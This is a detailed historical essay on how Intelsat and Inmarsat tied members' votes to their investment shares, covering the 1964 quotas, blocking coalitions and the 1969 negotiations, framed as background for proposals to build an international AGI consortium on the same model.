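# Votes by investment share in Intelsat and Inmarsat, and their use as a model for a shared AI consortium

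## What Intelsat and Inmarsat were, and how shares gave votes

Intelsat and Inmarsat were international organisations that ran communications satellites for their member countries. Intelsat, which eleven countries formed in 1964, carried telephone calls, data and television between continents. Inmarsat was formed in 1979 to connect ships at sea, and later served aircraft too. Both raised their capital from their members. In the bodies that decided how to spend it, members had votes roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites, so a telephone company that sent a lot of traffic through the system owed a large share of the capital and had a large share of the votes. Both organisations eventually transferred their satellites to private companies.

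Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for an international AI consortium draw on Intelsat because it is a rare case in which a country with a long technological lead chose to share ownership of a commercially and strategically important system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) argued that weighted votes left the United States in primary control while giving its allies real influence. It also argued that a similar bargain might suit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all paid mental work as well as the best people can.

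### How a satellite carries a call, and why that took many countries

A communications satellite is a radio relay in orbit. It amplifies a signal from one ground station and sends it to another, perhaps across an ocean. Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history on NASA's website, recounts how John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, compared three designs in 1954 and 1955. These were a passive "mirror" that would only reflect signals, a repeater in a medium orbit, and a repeater in an orbit that takes 24 hours. Pierce estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 calls at once and wondered whether it might be worth a billion dollars. The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, could carry 36 calls and cost 30 to 50 million dollars.

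The choice of orbit affected which countries a system could serve. A medium-orbit satellite, some 4,000 miles up, moves across the sky, so continuous service requires a fleet of satellites and ground antennas that can track them. A satellite in a 24-hour orbit above the equator, more than 20,000 miles up, stays over one spot. Its ground stations can therefore be simpler, which matters a good deal to a country without much traffic to pay for them. The first commercial satellite, Early Bird, went into a 24-hour orbit in April 1965. It could carry 240 simultaneous telephone calls or one television channel, according to Comsat (1978), the American company that ordered it. Whalen puts this at almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables, for about a tenth of the price.

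American equipment alone could not provide the service. *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, gives the example of a telephone call from the United States to France. The call travels through the American telephone network to an American ground station, up to the satellite, down to a station on the other side of the Atlantic, and into the French network. Somebody had to build that second station, and early stations had dishes 100 feet across and could cost as much as 10 million dollars. A satellite operator also needed a country's permission to use radio frequencies there, set up ground stations and connect with the domestic telephone system, so a single ministry could keep a satellite system out of its country. In many countries, GAO noted, the authority that granted permission was also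 the monopoly provider of post and telephones.

More countries had to agree on frequencies, because a satellite's signal reaches many countries at once and can interfere with their existing radio services. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio, held a conference on space frequencies in Geneva in October and November 1963. According to ITU's account of the *Extraordinary Administrative Radio Conference to allocate frequency bands for space radiocommunication purposes*, seventy states took part and raised the share of the frequency table open to space services from about 1 per cent to about 15. This included 2,800 megahertz for communications satellites to share with other services. Each country had one vote on such questions, as Forethought points out, so the United States depended on the votes of states that had no satellites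 and no prospect of building any.

### The American lead

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, but the United States led in communications satellites, beginning with SCORE in 1958. Part of this lead came from AT&T, which had much of the early research and handled nearly all the international telephone traffic that started in the United States. In 1960 it asked the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, for permission to launch an experimental satellite, which it meant to follow quickly with a working system. The rest of the lead came from the government. NASA paid for two competing designs, Relay from the electronics company RCA and Syncom from Hughes Aircraft, and launched AT&T's Telstar at AT&T's expense. By 1964 two satellites of each type had worked in orbit. Only Syncom used the 24-hour orbit.

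The rockets were American too. Whalen credits Delta launchers with putting all the early communications satellites into orbit, and their first stage was a military missile, the Thor. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system but gave up the idea because their technology was not good enough.

By the summer of 1964, the Americans had working prototypes, rockets and the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company formed under an Act of Congress. Comsat had ordered Early Bird from Hughes in April and raised about 200 million dollars from investors in June. But the Americans did not control the foreign ground stations that international calls would need. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan all had ground stations by the time Early Bird flew, several of which came out of earlier experiments with Telstar and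 the NASA satellites.

### Main dates

- **1962.** President Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August. It commits the United States to a global commercial system built with other countries, and makes a private company, the future Comsat, the American participant.
- **1964.** Two linked agreements open for signature in Washington on 20 August and create Intelsat on an interim basis, with Comsat as manager.
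- **1973.** Permanent agreements, which the members had finished negotiating in 1971, come into force on 12 February. The organisation's own histories sometimes give this as its founding year.
- **1979.** The convention that creates Inmarsat, adopted in London in 1976, comes into force on 16 July. Service begins in 1982.
- **1999.** On 15 April Inmarsat's commercial business passes to a company, Inmarsat Ltd. An intergovernmental body, IMSO, stays behind to oversee satellite services for safety at sea.
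- **2001.** On 18 July Intelsat transfers its satellites and its name to a private company. The intergovernmental remainder, ITSO, has 149 member states and monitors the company's public service obligations. SES, another satellite operator, completed its purchase of that company in 2025, as ITSO (2025) records.

### What they owned and whom they served

The treaties call the property that members held in common the "space segment". The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, defines this as the satellites and the equipment that tracks, commands and monitors them. The ground stations that sent and received calls were not common property. National telephone companies and ministries generally owned them, and so kept control over access to their own countries.

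Intelsat was a wholesaler whose main task was to supply satellite capacity, on a commercial basis and without discrimination, for international services open to the public: telephony, telegraphy, telex, fax, data and television relay. It could also carry some domestic traffic, such as calls between parts of a country separated by an ocean. National telephone companies bought capacity from Intelsat and sold calls to the public at their own prices. When GAO surveyed the two organisations in 1996, Intelsat had 139 member countries and 24 satellites.

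Inmarsat had eight satellites at that point, four of them spares. Its purpose was narrower than Intelsat's. The *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976), in the United Nations Treaty Series, gave it the task of providing the space segment for better communication with ships, above all for distress calls and safety. Ships of all nations could use it, even if their countries had not joined. The Convention also let Inmarsat lease satellites, whereas Intelsat's treaty assumed ownership. In its first years, Inmarsat leased capacity on the American Marisat and the European Marecs. The first satellite it owned was launched in October 1990.

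### Two agreements and two kinds of member

Each organisation was set up under two agreements. States signed the first, a treaty that set out the organisation's purpose, its governing bodies and the rights of its members. A state for which this treaty was in force was called a Party. The second, the operating agreement, covered who paid in capital, how to measure traffic and what members got back. A government could sign the operating agreement itself or designate a telecommunications body, public or private, to do so. Whichever of them signed was called the Signatory, and it paid in the capital and held the share.

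For the United States, the Party was the federal government and the Signatory was Comsat, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Most countries instead designated a state-owned telephone company, such as France Telecom (GAO, *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act*, 2004), and others designated a government department. The interim arrangements of 1964 already had this two-part structure, and Inmarsat's founders adopted it twelve years later with few changes.

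### From use to share, and from share to votes

A Signatory's investment share was its percentage of all utilisation, meaning use of the space segment. The *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976) measures utilisation by the charges levied for it. Charges work as a measure because, under the Intelsat treaty, the rate for a given type of use was the same for all applicants. The investment share then determined the Signatory's financial position and most of its political position.

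If a telephone company's traffic accounts for a tenth of all charges, its investment share is a tenth. The company then owes a tenth of the money the organisation needs for new satellites. Income from charges first covers running costs, and the rest goes to the Signatories by share, so the company receives a tenth of it. Part of this money repays capital, and part is a return on capital, which the treaties call "compensation for use of capital". The company's representative also casts about a tenth of the votes in the body that orders the satellites and sets the charges.

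The shares changed with each Signatory's use of the satellites. At each reset, Signatories whose percentages had risen paid for their larger stakes, and those whose percentages had fallen received money for what they gave up. The price was based on the organisation's accounts (broadly, the cost of its property, less depreciation and debts), so nobody had to find a willing seller or negotiate. Even a Signatory that did not use the satellites kept a small minimum share and made the payments that came with it.

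This arrangement removes much of the reason to argue over prices. If charges are too high, a company with a tenth of the use pays a tenth of the excess, then gets a tenth of the surplus back as an owner. As long as shares keep up with use, neither heavy nor light users can gain at the other's expense from how charges are set. If shares lagged, a Signatory with a large share and little traffic would profit from high charges that others paid. This is a practical reason to reset shares often, apart from fairness in voting.

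### Equal votes and fixed shareholdings

Most international organisations give each state one vote, as Intelsat did in some of its bodies. Each Party, whether Monaco or the United States, had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and decided on treaty amendments. Each Signatory likewise had one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, which set general rules on matters such as access for ground stations. Article VIII of the 1971 *Agreement* is explicit about this, although Forethought's summary table lists weighted voting for that body. Votes depended on investment share for substantive decisions of the Board of Governors, which approved budgets and contracts, set charges and was responsible for building and running the satellites. Inmarsat had an Assembly with equal votes and a Council with weighted ones.

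If members had equal votes on spending, a majority who had invested very little could commit the money of the few who supplied most of it. Weighting votes by use removes that problem, but it gave poorer countries little say in the decisions that shaped their service, because they had little traffic.

An ordinary company, such as Comsat, avoids the same problem with fixed shareholdings. In 1964 Comsat sold ten million shares at 20 dollars each, half to the public and half to telecommunications carriers. AT&T sold its holding of 2,895,750 shares in 1973, according to Comsat's chronology. The size of that holding did not depend on how many calls AT&T sent by satellite. An investor in such a company keeps its votes until it sells its shares, and a newcomer has to buy shares from an existing holder or wait for a new issue.

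Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, investment shares were percentages of total use, so a Signatory whose traffic grew more slowly than everyone else's lost votes even if it sent more calls every year. The country that began with most of the traffic was therefore bound to lose influence as the system spread. The earlier 1964 agreements had instead fixed each founder's percentage in advance, based on forecasts of telephone traffic.

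## 1962 to 1964: votes set by forecast telephone traffic

When Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, nobody in Washington had worked out how a shared satellite system would make decisions. The voting formula was negotiated over the next two years, mainly with Western Europe. Most of the telephone traffic that could pay for the satellites ran between the United States and Europe, so the Americans needed European agreement to carry it.

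### The Act of 1962

The Act mainly settled who would own the American part of the system. According to Forethought, the Defense Department preferred a private owner because it thought that would be quicker, while the State Department preferred a public one so that it could deal with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department did too because it feared a monopoly. Congress made Comsat a private company with some public influence. Six of its fifteen directors represented the international telephone and telegraph carriers, six represented the general public, and the President appointed three.

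The Act addressed foreign participation only in broad and generous language. William Gilbert Carter, for about a year the only State Department official working full time on space communications, told Seavey (1985), in *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*, that there was "no plan at all" behind it. The bill implied that Comsat would make the foreign arrangements and take advice from the State Department. Several senators disliked this and held up the bill for weeks, until the administration agreed to extra hearings. At these hearings, Secretary of State Dean Rusk stated for the record that the President, acting through the Secretary, decides which negotiations are matters of foreign policy. Carter had prepared this argument with Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser. The Americans later negotiated through joint delegations, in which officials led on the political terms and Comsat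 on money and operations.

In September 1962 Britain and Canada asked what the Americans had in mind. Some of Carter's colleagues wanted to decline because they had nothing to say. Carter thought a refusal would look bad after so much talk of sharing, and wrote a position paper for a meeting in Washington at the end of October. The paper offered other countries part-ownership of the satellites, a role in decisions and a chance to compete for contracts.

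### Why Washington wanted weighted votes and few negotiators

A few people in the State Department would have preferred an organization like the United Nations, with one vote for each country. Carter and most of the others thought this would produce a debating society and years of delay. According to Forethought, the Americans expected the Soviet Union to stall any talks held at the UN and developing countries to insist on equal votes. The Americans wanted to move quickly to get credit for a success in space while they were ahead, and because they worried that new transatlantic cables, planned for 1966, would take the traffic first.

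They therefore began with the countries whose traffic was essential to the system. According to Carter, these were Western Europe and Canada, and then Australia and Japan. Forethought gives a more political explanation, that the United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans. Both explanations could be true, but the 1964 voting rules fit the second very well, as the arithmetic below shows.

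Weighted votes also suited the Europeans, at least compared with most of the world. Slotten (2015) notes in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* that Britain explicitly took the International Monetary Fund as its model. A country's votes in the Fund depend largely on how much money it subscribes.

The Europeans could also have rented satellite channels and left the ownership and the votes to Comsat, and several of them were interested in doing this for the first satellite. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting in Rome in February 1964, said that renting would be simpler to negotiate and would leave the United States with the most control. But European interest in investing had revived, largely because Britain seemed ready to invest, and investors would expect a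 say in decisions. The paper also said that American bargaining power might be greatest in the early years, while the country had a monopoly of the rockets and the technology.

### Why Europe negotiated as a bloc

Comsat wanted to talk to each country separately. Telephone companies had always arranged cables this way, and Carter says the American carriers pressed Comsat to continue the practice because they did not want foreign ministries involved. The Europeans concluded that Comsat would use separate talks to overcome them one at a time. By early 1964, 22 governments belonged to a European Conference on Satellite Communications, and they had chosen an Italian diplomat, Egidio Ortona, to speak for them all.

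The disagreement peaked that March. In Rome the Americans had agreed to receive a European negotiating team, but Comsat then changed its mind, and Chayes had to offer informal talks with one country at a time. Ortona replied that the members were "determined to negotiate in common". Two days later, Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that Comsat might at last have realised that separate talks were impossible. A British official had told the Americans that Britain and France agreed on every point and considered the political stakes enormous. Chayes soon announced that an American delegation would come to Europe in April.

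Raising enough money did not free the Americans from needing European agreement. The 200 million dollars that Comsat raised from investors in June matched the treaty's estimate for the whole space segment, though Carl Reber, who joined the company in July, told Safely (1984), in *Interview with Carl Reber*, that fees took almost 4 million of it. Carter thought the size of the share issue was partly a negotiating ploy, because it let Comsat tell the British that it did not need their money. But Comsat still needed their traffic, and Carter was clear that the system could not have covered its costs without broad European agreement.

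The Defense Department hoped to reserve half of Comsat's system for the American government. Sweden and Austria reportedly said flatly that they could not take part in such a system, and Chayes pointed out that this gave the Defense Department its own reasons not to irritate the Europeans. Forethought argues that the European bloc also helped Washington, because a single negotiation was faster than a series of separate ones would have been.

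The Europeans wanted a regular meeting at which each country would have an equal voice, even if the meeting decided nothing. Comsat's chairman, Leo Welch, refused, so the interim arrangements had no such body. The Europeans did obtain a promise to renegotiate the whole arrangement by the end of the decade.

Comsat itself nearly backed out. In *Interview with Richard Colino* (Seavey, 1985), Colino, then a lawyer at the American regulator, said that some of the company's directors balked at the draft agreements in June 1964. He said the government used National Guard planes to bring in enough directors for a vote, and that Welch and the company's president threatened to resign if the board did not approve. Colino was not at the meeting and was repeating what others had said. Representatives of 19 countries met in July to settle the texts, and 11 countries signed on 20 August, according to *Interim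 Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an American law journal.

### From traffic forecasts to quotas

Each founder's quota, a fixed percentage, determined its share of the costs, property and votes. According to Forethought, the traffic estimates behind the quotas covered international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, and the domestic calls raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

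Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the founders have 100 units of international traffic between them and the United States accounts for 50. Adding 20 units of American calls to distant islands raises its share to 70 out of 120, or 58 per cent, and lowers everybody else's, even though their traffic hasn't changed. Counting these calls therefore gave a good many more votes to the United States, which had the most far-flung domestic network. There was a reasonable case for counting them, since a call from San Francisco to Honolulu crosses an ocean and a satellite could carry it as easily as a call to London.

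HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's printed text of both agreements, lists the quotas as percentages in an annex but gives no formula for them. France and Germany have identical quotas, so bargaining, or at least generous rounding, probably played some part. In the table below, the quotas come from the annex and the other two columns are calculations. The last column assumes that later members take the full 17 per cent that the treaty allowed them.

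| Country | Quota, 1964 (%) | Portion of the $200 million estimate ($ million) | Quota after full dilution (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 61.0 | 122.0 | 50.63 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 16.8 | 6.97 |
| France | 6.1 | 12.2 | 5.06 |
| Germany | 6.1 | 12.2 | 5.06 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.11 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 5.5 | 2.28 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.83 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.66 |
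| Switzerland | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.66 |
| Belgium | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| Spain | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| Netherlands | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Sweden | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| Denmark | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Norway | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Portugal | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Ireland | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Austria | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Vatican City | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 percent, which must be a typo for 61.0. A quota of 60.1 percent would fall to 49.88 percent when fully diluted, but Forethought also says the United States could never lose its majority.

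Soviet officials objected to the basis of the calculation when they met an American delegation in Geneva on 15 June 1964. According to a telegram that the US State Department has since published, they asked why the United States should have majority control based on telephone traffic, with so little regard to television. They added that radio frequencies belonged to all countries. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, which was a different justification from traffic and probably a more candid one.

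### How the Interim Committee voted

The governing body was the Interim Communications Satellite Committee (the Interim Committee). To have a representative on it, a Signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent, either alone or combined with those of other Signatories. Nine of the founders qualified alone. Denmark, Norway and Sweden together had exactly 1.5 per cent, as did Spain and Portugal together. Each representative had as many votes as the quota, or combined quotas, of the Signatories they represented.

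Article V of the main agreement required the Interim Committee to try for unanimity first, and Forethought reports that it reached most of its decisions that way. If it could not agree unanimously, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so Comsat, with 61.0 votes, could carry an ordinary motion against all the other members. A quorum required representatives with at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member held, or 69.5 in total. Neither Comsat alone nor the other members, who had 39 votes between them, could therefore hold a meeting.

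On fourteen matters the treaty demanded more than a majority. The votes in favour had to exceed the vote of the largest member by at least 12.5, which in 1964 meant 73.5 votes. Some of these matters concerned the system itself:

- the type of satellite system
- standards for ground stations
- budgets, by major category
- the charge for each unit of use
- contracts above 500,000 dollars
- launches
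- Comsat's fee as manager

The others were adjustments to the accounts, calls for extra capital, quotas for new signatories, financial terms for countries that joined later, withdrawals, proposed amendments to the operating agreement, and the rules of procedure. Together they covered most of what a government or telephone company would care about.

For some of these decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the Interim Committee had not decided within sixty days. These were the choice of satellite system for the first global service, which the founders hoped to complete in late 1967, and the budgets, contracts and launches for that service and for the experimental satellite of 1965. Decisions on charges, new members' quotas and Comsat's fee always required 12.5.

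The Europeans might well have wanted to hold out over the choice of satellite system. Carter recalled that AT&T and many European telephone administrations favoured medium-altitude satellites, which made sense only on busy routes. Calls between the global north and south went through London or Paris at the time, and he believed the Europeans wanted to keep it that way. Satellites in a 24-hour orbit needed simpler ground stations, so poorer countries could connect directly. At the ITU's 1963 conference in Geneva, the Americans had invited delegates to telephone their ambassadors in New York through a Syncom satellite, to prove that the delay on the line was tolerable. Carter thought this settled the argument in practice, but the 1964 treaty still left the type of satellite open.

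### Who could block whom

The following table calculates how many votes various partners could add to Comsat's own in 1964, and whether that was enough.

| Partners voting with Comsat | Votes beyond Comsat's | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Britain alone | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and Italy | 10.7 | No | Yes |
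| Britain and Canada | 12.15 | No | Yes |
| France and Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and France (or Germany) | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain | 16.9 | Yes | Yes |

The European founders had 30.5 votes in all. If they voted together, Comsat could get only 8.5 votes elsewhere, four short of the 12.5 it needed, so they could block a decision on any of the fourteen matters. But a motion would have passed if Britain, France or Germany had joined Canada, Australia and Japan in voting with Comsat. Italy's defection alone would not have been enough.

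After sixty days, the required margin fell to "not less than" 8.5 votes on some matters. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so the United States could then act on those matters without a single European vote if it persuaded all three. The match seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and it gave each of these countries considerable leverage whenever Europe was opposed. Britain, the second-largest member, had a tenth of a vote too few to carry an American proposal on its own.

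None of these coalitions could adopt a proposal that the United States opposed. If the American quota is *s*, all the other members together have 100 − *s* votes, and on the fourteen matters they need at least *s* + 12.5. They can reach that only if *s* is 43.75 or less, or 45.75 or less where the margin has fallen to 8.5. The American quota was 61.0, so the American veto was secure. The special majorities did let the allies block some American proposals, if enough of them agreed.

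### Newcomers and the 17 per cent limit

Article XII opened the system to any member of the ITU. To make room for a newcomer, the Interim Committee reduced all existing quotas in proportion, but the original quotas of all newcomers together could not exceed 17 per cent. If they took the whole amount at once, each founder would keep 83 per cent of its quota, and the American share would be 61 × 0.83 = 50.63 per cent. If they joined one after another, the earlier newcomers would share in the later reductions and the founders would keep slightly more. New members therefore could not reduce the American quota below 50.63 per cent, which left Comsat with a majority of its own on ordinary matters. A limit any higher than about 18 per cent would have let the American quota fall below half.

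By the time the treaty closed for signature in February 1965, 26 more governments had signed, among them India, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. If they had divided the full 17 per cent equally, each would have had about 0.65 per cent and needed two partners to get a seat. At the Geneva meeting the Soviet officials had also complained that the Interim Committee could impose onerous terms on countries that joined after the six months. Chayes answered that such terms would violate the agreements and American law. But the treaty does leave the financial conditions to the Interim Committee, as one of the fourteen matters, so the United States and a few partners would have set them.

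Dilution also changed the coalitions. At its limit, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only 7.06 votes together, and the United States would have needed about one and a half votes beyond theirs to break a deadlock. Europe lost more. Forethought says that the 12.5 rule made at least some European votes necessary, which was true in August 1964. By calculation, it stopped being true once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent, because their votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan would then add up to 12.5. This assumes that all of them had seats and voted with the Americans, which nobody could count on. Still, every quota granted to a country in Asia, Africa or Latin America made it harder for Europe to block decisions alone.

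### What a quota bought besides votes

Each Signatory paid its quota of the cost of designing and building the space segment, and owned the same percentage of the segment. The treaty put the cost at $200 million, so Comsat's share was $122 million and the Vatican's was $100,000. The costs included what Comsat had spent on the project before August 1964, but not rocket development, except for any changes made to suit the satellites. Signatories received the part of users' charges that repaid capital or provided a return on it, divided by quota.

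Nobody had to contribute beyond the original estimate. If the Interim Committee called for more, a Signatory could decline, and the others could take up its portion and have their quotas raised. Before the Interim Committee could decide to go above 300 million dollars, all the Signatories had to hold a special conference. A member could therefore gain votes by contributing more, but the treaty had no procedure for raising its votes if it used the satellites more. A telephone company whose traffic doubled would pay twice as much in charges and keep the same quota.

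Access to technical knowledge did not depend on the size of a Signatory's quota. Every Signatory, and anyone in its country, could use inventions and data from the Interim Committee's contracts without paying royalties, but only for the joint space segment. A firm in Norway therefore had the same rights as one in California. Rocket technology was excluded, as were contracts that Comsat had signed before August 1964, such as the one for Early Bird. Comsat promised only its best efforts to have inventions from those earlier contracts shared.

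European governments hoped for manufacturing work too. Article X required the Interim Committee and Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. When tenders were comparable in quality, delivered price and timing, the two bodies also had to try to spread contracts and major subcontracts among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. On that basis, British firms could hope for about 8 per cent of the work and American firms for 61 per cent. But the quotas only mattered when tenders were comparable, and in 1964 only American companies had built a working communications satellite.

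## 1964 to 1971: the dispute over American control

In 1964 the founders agreed on voting rules meant to last only a few years. Article IX of the main agreement gave the Interim Committee until 1 January 1969 to recommend permanent terms. The United States then had to call a conference, and all the governments promised to try to have new agreements in force by 1 January 1970, but the agreements took effect three years late.

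The deadline had little force. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of US State Department briefing papers, Doyle and Miller (1968) noted that the interim agreements would continue until permanent ones replaced them. The interim agreements didn't specify how many members had to approve the permanent ones. Comsat would therefore keep its majority for as long as the talks lasted, so the other members had more reason to hurry than the Americans did.

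### Why both sides expected American bargaining power to fall

Carter told Seavey that the word "interim" was largely an American idea, and that it appealed to the Europeans because they were so far behind. They feared that a permanent agreement would lock in American dominance. They were also starting to plan their own rockets, and expected better terms once they had caught up a little. American officials had made a similar forecast in February 1964, when they wrote that their bargaining power might be greatest in the early years.

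Comsat was more hopeful, and Carter thought it expected to keep a leading role by running the system well. Other officials doubted this. Colino told Seavey that senior people in the government had said of Comsat's insistence on being sole manager, "Let them do it, they'll hang themselves." Colino thought Comsat could have kept more of the job for longer if it had agreed in 1964 to a small international secretariat that handled only languages and conferences.

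### The Interim Committee at work

The Interim Committee met six to eight times a year, by Colino's account, and had 18 representatives by 1968. The unanimity that Forethought reports is weak evidence that the members were content, because Comsat could pass an ordinary motion alone and a member who disagreed gained little by forcing a vote. France openly opposed the Intelsat IV satellites until the autumn of 1968.

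The 18 representatives spoke for 48 countries. Intelsat had 67 members by the time the conference met, so about 19 had no representative. Thirteen Arab countries had to pool their quotas to get one seat. From 1966 the Interim Committee gave each small new member a quota of 0.05 per cent, whatever its expected traffic, because such members kept asking for more than a token stake.

For its report on permanent terms, the Interim Committee counted each representative equally instead of weighting them by quota, so Comsat counted as one of 18. In the report, a "substantial majority" meant 14 to 17 representatives. At a meeting in November 1968, for instance, 16 representatives supported a single global system, France abstained and one was absent.

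According to Doyle and Miller, most members thought Comsat was a competent manager but objected to its being both manager and largest owner. Because Intelsat had no legal personality, it couldn't sign contracts, so Comsat signed them on the members' behalf. The Swiss and French complained that the American regulator had interfered in the Intelsat III programme after the members had agreed on it. The US government later exempted Comsat's work as manager from the regulator's rules on buying equipment.

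Several West European governments also objected to how Intelsat awarded contracts. They wanted its orders to support their space industries, but the 1964 procurement rules favoured the more experienced American firms.

### The fight over regional systems

Since 1962 American policy had been to create one global system, and Carter claimed credit for putting the word "single" into the first position paper. France wanted a loose federation of regional systems instead. American officials believed that France expected the United States to dominate the Americas, the Soviet Union to dominate Asia, and itself to dominate Europe and Africa.

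The Americans had a technical argument against this. A ground station could work with only one satellite at a time, so a country that joined two systems might need two stations. Doyle and Miller put the price of the most recent station at $2.75 million and a small country's investment in the satellites at only about $50,000. A second station would therefore hurt poor countries most, and they would also remain dependent on whichever large country dominated their region.

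The Americans relied mainly on their control of rocket launches. J. D. O'Connell, who directed the Office of Telecommunications Management at the White House, wrote in *INTELSAT Conference* (1968) that nobody could set up a regional system without a launch. He wanted the United States to refuse to launch any satellite that didn't fit Intelsat's objectives. He didn't want to promise even Canada a launch for its domestic satellite without safeguards for Intelsat. Otherwise, he argued, France would ask for the same help with its Symphonie satellite and accuse the North Americans of rigging the rules. O'Connell also feared that a looser policy would help the Soviet Union recruit countries for Intersputnik, its proposed rival to Intelsat.

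The American side was divided over a European proposal to allow separate systems for compact groups of countries with economic or cultural ties. These groups would consult Intelsat but not need its approval. According to O'Malley (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, John Johnson of Comsat recommended voting for the proposal. Miller at the State Department was inclined to disagree, and O'Malley, who worked for O'Connell, advised voting against it.

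### What the delegations wanted

In October 1967 the United States proposed that each member's share of investment should match its share of satellite use, recalculated every year. Votes on the governing body would be proportional to investment, but no member could hold more than 50 per cent. Important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so any member with more than a third could block them. Doyle and Miller expected the American share of use to stay above a third for at least three to five years.

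A year later they concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable", because the Europeans and others would object too strongly. They wanted something in return for giving it up, such as a guaranteed number of years for Comsat as manager. Rather than accept any cut in American votes, they preferred a rule that no two members could block a decision. The United States would lose very little under that rule, because it could almost always find two more members unwilling to overrule it.

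In a joint paper in October 1968, the European governments said they wanted votes to be less unequal than investments, and a rule that the two or three largest investors together could neither block a decision nor force one through. The Americans could accept a rule against blocking by two members, so on vetoes the two sides disagreed only about blocking by three.

The Europeans and Americans were further apart on the other institutions. The Europeans wanted an assembly of governments as the supreme body, while the Americans preferred something closer to a shareholders' meeting. Doyle and Miller advised giving the assembly whatever would improve its prestige without taking basic decisions away from the governing body. The European paper also called for international civil servants to take over management gradually, although Britain, Italy, Spain and Belgium reportedly didn't feel bound by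 this.

The conference on the rules to replace the Interim Committee opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The draft rules of the conference gave each of the 67 delegations one vote and required two-thirds of them to approve the final texts. The United States had more than half the votes in the Interim Committee, but the State Department had decided against asking for weighted votes at the conference because the other members would take the request as proof that the Americans meant to dominate Intelsat.

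Countries outside Intelsat, such as the Soviet Union, could attend the conference only as observers. Richardson (1969) greeted them alongside the delegates in *Welcoming Remarks*. The draft rules allowed observers to speak if the chairman invited them, but not to vote. Some American officials worried that a permanent American veto would discourage the Soviet bloc from joining. Yugoslavia became the first East European member in early 1970 (Comsat, 1970), but the Soviet Union stayed out.

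### Rival formulas for shares

In Committee III of the conference, which dealt with finance, the American delegation gave an example of how shares would follow use. If a member had a quota of 3 per cent and accounted for 4 per cent of use, it would buy another 1 per cent of the investment. Members with little or no traffic would have a fixed "base share". Most delegations that gave a figure for this suggested 0.05 per cent, but the Philippines wanted half that, to make it cheaper for poorer countries to join.

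Kuwait proposed a much larger fixed portion, with 40 per cent of the shares divided equally among all members and the other 60 per cent divided according to use. The next table uses the traffic forecasts for 1970 that Kuwait submitted, which left out domestic traffic and assumed 65 members.

| Member | Share by use alone (%) | Share under Kuwait's formula (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 31.6 | 19.58 |
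| United Kingdom | 10.3 | 6.80 |
| Japan | 5.0 | 3.62 |
| India | 2.4 | 2.06 |
| Argentina | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| Ceylon | 0.9 | 1.16 |
| Pakistan | 0.7 | 1.04 |
| Kuwait | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| A member with no traffic | 0.05 (base share) | 0.62 |

Kuwait's formula would have divided 40 per cent of the shares equally among the 65 members, giving each about 0.62 per cent, and the other 60 per cent in proportion to use. Members with less than the average 1.54 per cent of use would have gained, and those with more would have lost. The combined share of the three largest users would have fallen from 46.9 per cent to 30.0. If votes followed shares, those three together could not have blocked a decision that needed two-thirds, which would have given the Europeans the limit on vetoes they wanted.

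But it would also have cut Britain's share by a third, and Britain, Germany and Italy supported shares based on use. Developing countries were divided. Nigeria and Syria backed the 40 per cent portion, while Thailand, Iran and Ceylon supported shares based on use with a small minimum. Cost was probably one reason. If 50,000 dollars bought a share of 0.05 per cent, a member's equal portion under Kuwait's plan would have cost about 620,000 dollars. The plan let members decline most of their share, but they would then have lost the votes that came with it.

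None of these papers asked for completely equal votes on the governing body. Israel came closer than most, proposing to separate votes from investment and divide part of the voting power equally among the seats. Kuwait argued that if shares were based on use, fewer than ten countries would hold more than two-thirds of them. This slightly overstated its own figures, which gave the nine largest users 63.3 per cent.

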